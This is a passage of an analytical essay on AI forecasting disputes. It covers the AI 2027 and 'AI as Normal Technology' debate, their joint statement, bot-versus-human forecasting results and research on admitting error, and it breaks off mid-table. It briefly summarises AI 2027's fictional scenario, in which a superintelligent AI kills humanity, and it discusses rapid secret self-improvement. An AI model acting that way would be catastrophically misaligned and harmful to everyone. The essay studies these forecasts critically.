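Adversarial collaboration comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman recommended it to reduce the effect of people's motives on their reasoning, according to the encyclopaedia article *Adversarial collaboration*. Its best-known advocates today include Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who is one of Rosenberg's co-authors. They argue that scientists choose methods that favour their own conclusions, and that an opponent who helps design the study can prevent this. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, including Clark and Tetlock, complain that many scientific disputes go unresolved, although progress depends on rigorous tests of rival hypotheses.

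Psychologists can often run such a test within a year or two. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 participants in the United States. The collaborators tested three rival hypotheses about how people's political ideology relates to their willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, and they registered their plans before collecting data. The AI project had no equivalent experiment, so its participants could only agree on what to watch for and wait.

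Few scholars give up their theories, even when they have data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. The participants were describing themselves and their opponents, so the results may make the method look better than it is. Still, they suggest that the AI project's failure to produce agreement was fairly ordinary.

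Joint tests can also fail to address the main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that, in consciousness research, a test for which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. The AI project had the same difficulty. Mathematics problems are easy to judge but barely affected anyone's estimate, while the concerned group's favourite questions, such as whether experts would accept a solution to alignment, relied on judges the sceptics did not trust.

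### Saying in advance what would change your mind

The project follows the norm that people in a dispute should say in advance what would change their minds and by how much. Doing so did not produce agreement here, and people's first answers did not predict well what they would later do. It did show participants which arguments were a waste of time, which is useful even if nobody changes their mind. A worried researcher who wants to convince sceptics would do better to demonstrate a dangerous ability than to write another theoretical paper about one. Sceptics who want to reassure the worried would do better to discuss progress in alignment than economic growth.

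Understanding each other better can also make it less necessary for the two groups to agree. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. If enough sceptics think so, the two groups could support the same safety tests without agreeing on the risk of extinction. They would still disagree about measures with larger downsides, such as a long halt to AI development, where the size of the risk matters more.

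Anyone who tries this should spend an hour on each answer rather than ten minutes, and pick a judge whom both sides trust. They should also record their estimate again when the event happens or the deadline passes. In 2023, the participants said what they would think if AI solved a famous mathematical problem, so the organisers could now ask them whether they think what they said they would.

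## AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and their authors' joint statement

In April 2025, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" gave opposed accounts of where AI was heading, and readers soon treated them as the fast and slow ends of the debate. The two groups behind them argued for months in essays and conversations. In November they issued a joint statement listing eleven points of agreement, and readers can already check some of its forecasts.

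### A scenario and an essay

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American AI company. The company uses AI agents to do its research, and each generation helps build a better one. By the end of 2027, the company has a superintelligence. In one ending, competition with China keeps the company from stopping, and the AI kills humanity. In the other, the developers slow down in time and keep control.

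Researchers call this loop, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, *recursive self-improvement*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander defended the idea for the team and wrote that the loop would probably begin within 2 to 10 years. He expects continuous growth, but continuous growth can still be dangerously fast. The adopters who matter most in the scenario are AI companies, the government and the armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent the scenario.

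Two weeks later, by coincidence, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They divide AI's progress into three stages. Researchers invent new methods such as language models, companies build products with them, and people decide to use those products. Each stage can move only so fast, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They also think people can keep control of AI without a technical breakthrough.

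The word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* confused many readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to automate most mental work in the long run. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, asks whether the word suits a view that seems to allow something like AGI within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they feared it wouldn't convey their opposition to the view of AI as a coming superintelligence.

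### Why each side thought the other had missed the point

Alexander disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims in his reply. They declined to answer it point by point because they thought he had mostly talked past them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why this happened by describing both accounts as *worldviews*, meaning bundles of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, and predictions that support one another. Two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems almost self-evident to the people who hold it. Someone who interprets a single claim from the other worldview using their own assumptions will conclude that the opponent is "clueless".

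AI as Normal Technology predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. It argued that much of what happens in politics is unpredictable for anyone, and that trained people are already close to the limit. Alexander saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since evolution did not select anyone for accuracy in forecasting contests. Someone writing in 1980, he argued, would have mistaken professional pundits for the upper limit, but the superforecasters Philip Tetlock identified later beat them, and websites that combine many forecasts then beat the superforecasters.

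This baffled Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't think biology fixes human ability. They think people forecast well because of their training and tools, and will get better as both improve. The two sides agreed that forecasters had improved since 1980 and would probably improve further. It took two long essays to establish that they disagreed about whether huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in forecasting, as they do in chess.

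Recursive self-improvement caused similar confusion. Alexander called it the key disagreement and complained that Narayanan and Kapoor had treated it as a side issue. They answered that it isn't a crux for them, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the AI system, which cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes it a crux for them by the usual definition.

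"AI as Normal Technology" uses self-driving cars as an example of an outside obstacle. AI can learn chess in hours by playing itself, but cars took more than two decades to learn to drive because they needed experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data current AI needs, and future AI may need less. The question of how much data AI needs is more promising than most in the exchange, because researchers can measure how many examples a system needs to learn a new task.

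The two sides disagreed even about how much doctors already use AI. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and as a doctor himself he found the figure plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often to transcribe notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures could be accurate, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan might count toward the 76% but not the 12%.

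Better surveys would only partly resolve this disagreement, because Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters will determine how quickly AI changes the world, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the economy as a whole. If one laboratory automated its research next year and the average hospital hardly changed, each side could cite evidence for its view.

### The search for a near-term disagreement

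Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher whose 2025 keynote covered both present harms and extinction, brought the two groups together. In July 2025 he, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were "quite surprised when the effort failed". Carlini drafted a statement based on conversations there and elsewhere, which Kokotajlo, Larsen, Eli Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until all five thought it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the statement on its blog as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

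The five authors define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. They all expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and think strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. This agreement is mostly about definitions, because they still disagree about whether strong AGI is coming.

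| All five agree | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland add | Narayanan and Kapoor add |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | It will more likely than not arrive within ten years | It is not coming soon, and AI cannot reach it in a laboratory without long experience of the real world |
| AI will match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean a job is easy to automate, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
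| AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight in 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| Alignment is unsolved and must not be the only defence | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls can manage the effects of AI |
| Rapid, secret self-improvement would be dangerous | They expect rapid self-improvement | Outside obstacles could prevent it |

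They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They said companies should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their models, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. All five, including those who fear AI could kill everyone, thought it generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

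People can support the same policy for opposite reasons. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's argument a non sequitur, because a technology can have gradual effects at first and still differ from earlier ones. It says their policy conclusions may still be right, but because AI is not normal and the West needs strong defences.

### What happened to the shared predictions

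The benchmark prediction has held up so far, but it was hard to get wrong. The five expected AI to "saturate" most existing tests, or match or beat experts on them, within "the next few years". By December 2026, models had largely solved many of the tests that were hard when the five were writing. The five gave a date only for a stronger version, which covered every ability test in the technical reports for three leading models of 2025. They said only that this was possible by 2027 or 2028, so the prediction would not be false even if some of those tests were still unsaturated in 2029.

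The five also agreed that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful AI is, although they disagreed about how much. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found in July 2026 that popular language models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026). This supports the point, but the Berkeley test is itself a benchmark. Developers have released stronger models since July, and if those models score well on the test, people will have to argue again about what a high score means.

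The five jointly forecast that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". The second forecast already looks wrong. In November 2026, according to the AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude. A month earlier, with no human input, a Claude model had found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. AI is unlikely to lose this ability by 2029.

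The five could reply that they meant science in a broader sense. A computer can check a proof, while a new drug or an economic theory needs tests in the world, and deciding which question to ask is harder still. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) offers some evidence for that distinction. It reports that when leading AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" their papers. But in 2025 the five didn't restrict their forecast to open-ended research, and most readers would have taken it to include solving a famous problem in mathematics or computer science.

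### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor's separate prediction about forecasting has come much closer to failing than once seemed likely. Metaculus, a website for forecasting contests, regularly compares a team of its best bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. In the table, a score of zero would mean the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals won.

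| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the bots were far behind the professionals and seemed to be losing ground. By summer 2026, the ten professionals led the ten best bots by about a quarter of a point per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result was a tie. Four professionals beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

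In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than it sounds, because they particularly had in mind trained people working in teams, and the Cup ranks individual entrants. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports another tie on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, now thinks they are close. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how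 well it handles other kinds, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

The bots have tied with people but not meaningfully outperformed them, so the prediction has held so far. The tie doesn't show whose explanation is right, because both explanations allow for the bots catching up. The next few seasons will be far more informative than the last two, because the bots should level off if people are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, and keep improving if Alexander is right that the human level is nothing special.

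Someone will then have to decide what counts as "meaningfully". *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that the same result can look very small or very large, and that sports leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep their results uncertain. In a contest that unpredictable, a slight advantage may be the most anyone can get. The outcome also depends on which tools the people may use. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that advances in AI could improve the human side of the comparison as well. If the people may consult the best AI forecaster, a bot can beat them only if they make its forecasts worse, so the prediction becomes very hard to prove wrong. The original essay's condition, "simple automated tools", is fairer.

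AI might change forecasting even if it never beats a good team of forecasters, because it is faster and cheaper. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while Alexander says a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

### Whether agreement between rivals is a sign of accuracy

People tend to trust a claim more when opponents both accept it, and there is a good reason for this. Suppose that two forecasters are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent and they give the same answer, they are right 84% of the time:

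0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 ÷ 0.58 = 0.84

If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 70%. Rivals are less likely than friends to share every mistake, but the five had tried the same models and read much of the same research. All five were wrong about new science, at least in mathematics.

People who draft a statement together also tend to keep the claims that are vague enough for everyone to accept. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, meaning he thought it about as likely as not to arrive by then. Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. According to the statement, the *AI 2027* side "only barely" agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. If Kokotajlo gave it a 40% chance of arriving before then and Narayanan gave it 1%, both could honestly sign that claim. But if it did arrive in 2028, Kokotajlo would be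 mildly surprised, while Narayanan would have to abandon his worldview. Listing a probability for each of the five signatories would have shown any such difference.

The workshop's failure to find near-term disagreements is a real but partly unwelcome result. It means the two accounts resemble Bengio's line and curve, which pass through the same points and then separate. If both sides expect the same events until 2029, those events can't be evidence of who is right about what follows, unless something surprises one side much more than the other.

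In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but think its predictions about society were mostly wrong, and they say Kokotajlo conceded the point. Nardo (2026), who writes from within the safety community, reaches much the same verdict in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, and expects politics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on. This record is some reason to listen to Kokotajlo about what AI will be able to do and to be more careful about his account of how governments will respond. It doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are better at predicting society, which they say nobody can do in much detail.

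### How the positions moved

By the time of the joint statement, the *AI 2027* authors had already pushed their dates back. Even in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Larsen's and Lifland's were 2031, all later than 2027. They published another forecast in November 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their research focus more than their conclusions. In 2025 they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement and that they didn't discuss it much. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation. The first question on its agenda was how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society.

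Kapoor and colleagues chart the two camps by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Some people, including many heads of AI companies, take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. STABL belongs in the corner for people who take both seriously, and its founders think the other two groups have become polarised because too little work does so. In medicine, for example, one group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the other answers that clinical trials take years. STABL's founders want to ask how to speed up trials.

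The question about trials is a good one, but the chart is slanted in favour of the people who drew it. Alexander began his reply with an obstacle, the slow spread of technology, and gave reasons to think AI companies, governments and armies would get round it. Someone who has considered the obstacles and judged them weak has taken them seriously in the ordinary sense, but the chart has no obvious place for that person. The chart also fits awkwardly with the 2025 guide, which warned that people who try to mix the two worldviews risk an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

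### Putting disagreement on record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio's team, handles disagreement differently, treating everything from a slowdown to a dramatic acceleration before 2030 as plausible. A minister who reads it learns not to rely on a single forecast. But without probabilities, a range that wide is almost impossible to prove wrong, because nearly any outcome would fall within it.

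The joint statement's strengths are the opposite of the broad survey's. Its forecasts come from five named people, it lists most of their disagreements next to their agreements, and anyone can check the forecasts in 2029. But it covers only two positions. LeCun, who thinks language models are the wrong design, would dispute parts of it, and so would ethics researchers who think the companies exaggerate what their products do. Governments probably need the broad survey, while people who want to learn which forecasters to trust need more statements with names and dates.

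Moderated conversation seems to have done more for mutual understanding than the exchange of essays did. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten such conversations within a year. They say that people can correct misunderstandings immediately, and can ask stupid questions more easily when someone will edit the recording before publication. The only evidence is their own testimony, but the dispute over human biology and forecasting is the kind that one question could have cleared up. An advantage of essays is that other people can check the arguments later.

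Shared indicators are less developed than joint statements or moderated conversations. The five promised to work on measures that would help distinguish their two futures in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early warning of when agents can transform particular kinds of work. They also helped write a paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. For example, two agents might each complete 90 of 100 tasks. If the first always fails the same ten, its user can learn to do those by hand, but if the second fails a different ten each time, someone has to check all 100.

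A reader of the joint statement asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Benchmark saturation wouldn't, because both sides expect it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns how AI spreads, not how capable it is. A better indicator would be how much faster an AI company's research goes once AI does most of the work. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration when AI automates the whole process, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles to limit the speedup. Both sides could predict the size of the speedup now, but AI companies would need to publish the figures for anyone to check those predictions.

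## Public corrections of AI forecasts and the cost of admitting error

Some of the five people who signed the joint statement will probably have something to correct in 2029. How readily they correct it depends partly on how much they expect doing so to harm them. No study seems to have measured that harm among AI forecasters. Psychologists have measured it among scientists, mostly in their own field, where other laboratories failed to reproduce many well-known results in the 2010s.

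### How scientists judge colleagues who admit error

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists a story about a failed replication. About half imagined that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding of their own that they were proud of. The rest imagined this happening to someone else's finding. In some versions the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and in others the scientist still thought the effect was real. Participants answered 15 questions, such as whether people would suspect bad research practices or avoid working with the scientist. Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation.

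| Response to the failed replication | How participants expected others to judge them | How participants judged someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted being wrong | 2.85 | 2.09 |
| Stood by the finding | 2.90 | 2.38 |

Participants expected harsher treatment than they said they would give. They thought better of other scientists who admitted the error, but expected an admission to make almost no difference to their own reputation. They also expected an admission to make people more suspicious of the rest of their work (3.04, against 2.86 without one), though they were less suspicious of the rest of another scientist's work after an admission (2.05 against 2.27).

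The gap between the columns may make the participants look fairer than they are. One group answered questions beginning "Other scientists would" and the other answered questions beginning "I would", and most people think they are fairer than their colleagues. Fetterman and Sassenberg also recruited many participants through Twitter, where supporters of replication were probably overrepresented. Nobody in the study had actually had a finding overturned.

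In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to rate an imaginary "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, and then to rate X again after various events. The table gives some of the changes in ratings, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| What happened next | X's perceived ability | X's perceived ethics |
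|---|---|---|
| Someone else reproduced the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to reproduce it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to reproduce it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing one's own failure raised a scientist's perceived ability as much as being proved right did, and raised perceived ethics more. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar ratings, though they were more forgiving of a scientist who moved on. But the researchers also thought that a scientist with exciting, uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring, certain results, so colleagues' good opinion may do little to help someone whose contract is about to end.

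*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022), however, cites a survey of this design as a sign that scientists' fears may be well founded. Ratings of X fell when somebody else failed to reproduce X's result, especially if X criticised the attempt. They rose if X agreed that the original result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the results differed.

Ebersole and colleagues did not test what happens when one camp defends a finding and a rival camp attacks it, which is the usual situation in AI. A safety researcher who lowers their P(doom) might gain respect from sceptics and lose it among allies, and averaging the two groups' opinions would hide the difference.

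### Careers after a retraction

Retractions provide evidence from real careers about the effects of admitting error. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied 667 retracted papers and 45,039 earlier, unretracted papers by the same authors. They compared each earlier paper with others in its field that had been cited equally often before the retraction. When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, citations to their earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% from the fifth year on. When they had reported it, citations to their earlier papers showed no detectable drop. The retracted papers lost more than 80% of their citations either way.

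The average author had about 26 earlier papers, so a loss of a few per cent came to 2.4 citations a year across them, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper lost. Lu and colleagues accept that authors may mostly report errors that are innocent or easy to explain. Their result may therefore show that readers forgive small mistakes rather than reward authors for admitting them.

Other studies separate honest error from misconduct. Mongeon and Larivière (2014), in *Costly Collaborations*, followed 1,123 co-authors of 293 retracted biomedical papers for five years before and after the retraction, and found that retractions for fraud damaged careers more than retractions for error. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an analysis in which authors' other work lost 10% of its citations after a retraction,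 and 20% if the retraction involved misconduct. According to *Post retraction citations among manuscripts reporting a radiology-imaging diagnostic method*, retractions harm famous scientists more than others, but not when the cause was an honest mistake.

Junior researchers' careers seem to be the most at risk after a retraction. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) examined 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 and found that about 46% of their authors stopped publishing around the time of the retraction. Early-career researchers and those whose papers were retracted for misconduct were more likely to stop. Many junior researchers stop publishing without having a paper retracted, so the retractions did not cause all of these departures.

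Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, reached a different conclusion after analysing 5,972 retracted papers. The collaboration networks of authors with retractions changed no more than those of their "innocent coauthors", who had none. But if stigma spreads to people who worked with a disgraced author, both groups would suffer, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

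A failed forecast resembles an honest error, and a forecaster who announces it is doing the same thing as the authors who reported their own errors. On this evidence, the announcement should do little harm to an established person. There is less evidence about junior researchers whose employers or funders hold the view they are abandoning.

### Why most changes of mind stay private

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in an effect she had helped make famous. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to explain publicly how their own mistakes had led them to lose confidence in a finding they had published. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collected 13 of these statements. In one, Julia Strand described discovering a programming error behind her report that a pulsing circle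 reduced the effort of following speech. Her journal linked the original to a corrected article, whose title states that the circle *increases* the effort.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. About 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but the loss was on public record in only 17% of those cases. About 12%, or 38 people, had a case that met the project's strict rules. That is nearly three times the number of statements the project received from all of psychology, though the sample was not representative.

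Of those who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough to say anything, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to need correcting, and 33% worried about their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% worried about how others would perceive the change. People may be reluctant to admit to that worry, but the answers suggest that fear for their reputations was only part of why they kept quiet.

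Admitting error is also hard for personal reasons. Ebersole and colleagues note that scientists treat findings "like possessions", and that findings become part of their identities. Someone can expect applause for giving up a belief and still not want to lose it. Bengio's account of his own change of mind is mostly about this difficulty. The psychologists' scenarios cannot measure it, because their participants had nothing to give up.

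How hard AI researchers personally find it to admit an error probably depends on what they have to revise. Someone who still thinks AI is the most important problem in the world can easily move a forecast date by three years. It is much harder for that person to decide that the problem was never serious, or for a lifelong sceptic to decide that it was.

### Cotra's forecast of task lengths

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published AI forecasts for the end of the year. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it would take a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for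 a recent speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours. She saw roughly a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

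Her January forecast could still have come true when she withdrew it. At the old rate of doubling, 12 hours would have grown to about 35 by December, which was still inside her range. Reaching 100 hours would take about three doublings in ten months, so her new guess also depended on doubling becoming faster.

The measurement behind the correction was very noisy. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few long tasks and the model had solved most of them. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. She relied more on the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours, 14 of which the model could solve at least some of the time, and on reports that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler.

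Because Cotra had published percentiles, readers could see how far her forecast had moved and could later score it against other people's. One common method, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Cotra's range implies a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours. If the horizon turned out to be above 40 hours, she would score 0.64 and an imaginary rival who said 60% would score 0.16. If it didn't, she would score 0.04 and the rival 0.36.

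| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Cotra in January (20%) | Rival (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 hours | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 40 hours or less | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Had she written only that AI would get much better at programming, she could have claimed success either way.

Even so, researchers may never be able to score this forecast. Cotra expected that by December METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the best models. She also doubted that time horizons make sense beyond a few weeks of work, since a team can usually split a long project into shorter ones.

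### The AI 2027 authors and METR's report

The *AI 2027* authors have corrected themselves in both directions. In 2025 they moved their dates later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably reach this level in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

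Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the findings, though Cotra did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. In the year to October 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's models grew about twice as fast as in the year before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research was probably the large majority of the reason progress was still so fast.

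METR attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration to AI, and would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this number is to raise a total speed-up of 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, which would have been far less alarming, and 2.4 at the high end.

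Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. They published this failure prominently, admitted that they had no firm explanation for it, and asked readers to correct any mistakes. They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so the agreement between methods is weaker support for those dates than it looks.

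### Tadepalli's objection that people were updating too fast

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, had published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. On 22 November, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) backed away from that explainer. His correction was reassuring, which went against the mood of the safety researchers he was addressing.

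His most useful objection concerns the computers on which researchers test ideas. Cotra had worked out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff, using a simple model in which research labour and experimental computing power matter equally. With both measured relative to their previous trends,

speed-up in software progress = √(labour × experimental computing power)

If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and computing power for experiments has stayed on trend, labour must have become 2.5², or 6.25, times as productive. Cotra also allowed for ideas becoming harder to find, which raised the estimate to roughly 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff had reported in informal polls. But if computing power for experiments has doubled relative to trend, labour needs to be only 3.1 times as productive, and if it has quadrupled, only 1.6 times. Tadepalli thinks some increase in this computing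 power is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a large part of the explanation, but had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments.

Tadepalli also thinks the staff's estimates are implausible. In the model he uses, a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked about having the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributes. Much like the polls he uses them to discredit,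 the answers are also guesses about a hypothetical choice.

He calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and probability theory gives his suspicion some support. As the example of Nina and her safety test showed, someone who expects the next piece of news to shorten their timelines should have shortened them already. But a run of surprises in one direction doesn't prove that people are overreacting. If they all began with the same mistake, such as assuming too low a rate of growth, news will keep moving their forecasts in the same direction until they correct it.

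### Who was wrong, and in which direction

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also scored his own prediction that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

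Todd's scoring suggests that forecasters had usually moved too little rather than too much, which counts against Tadepalli's general complaint. It does not show whether METR's particular estimate was right. In the spring, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was "too early to tell". Revenue and test scores measure progress, so his results do not show that people who fear extinction were right about the danger.

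People worried about AI have made the opposite error and overstated its risks. In January 2024, with elections due that year in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI makes it cheap to produce. Large-scale manipulation of elections with AI did not happen that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The forum had polled experts from many fields, not mainly AI researchers. Its ranking also gave no number of votes or elections that AI would change, so nobody can say exactly how wrong it was.

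The same difficulty affects some of the best-known claims about AGI. In March 2025, eNCA's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* quoted Dario Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026" and Yann LeCun as saying that enlarging language models would not produce human-level AI.

| Forecast | Deadline | What would settle it | Stated uncertainty |
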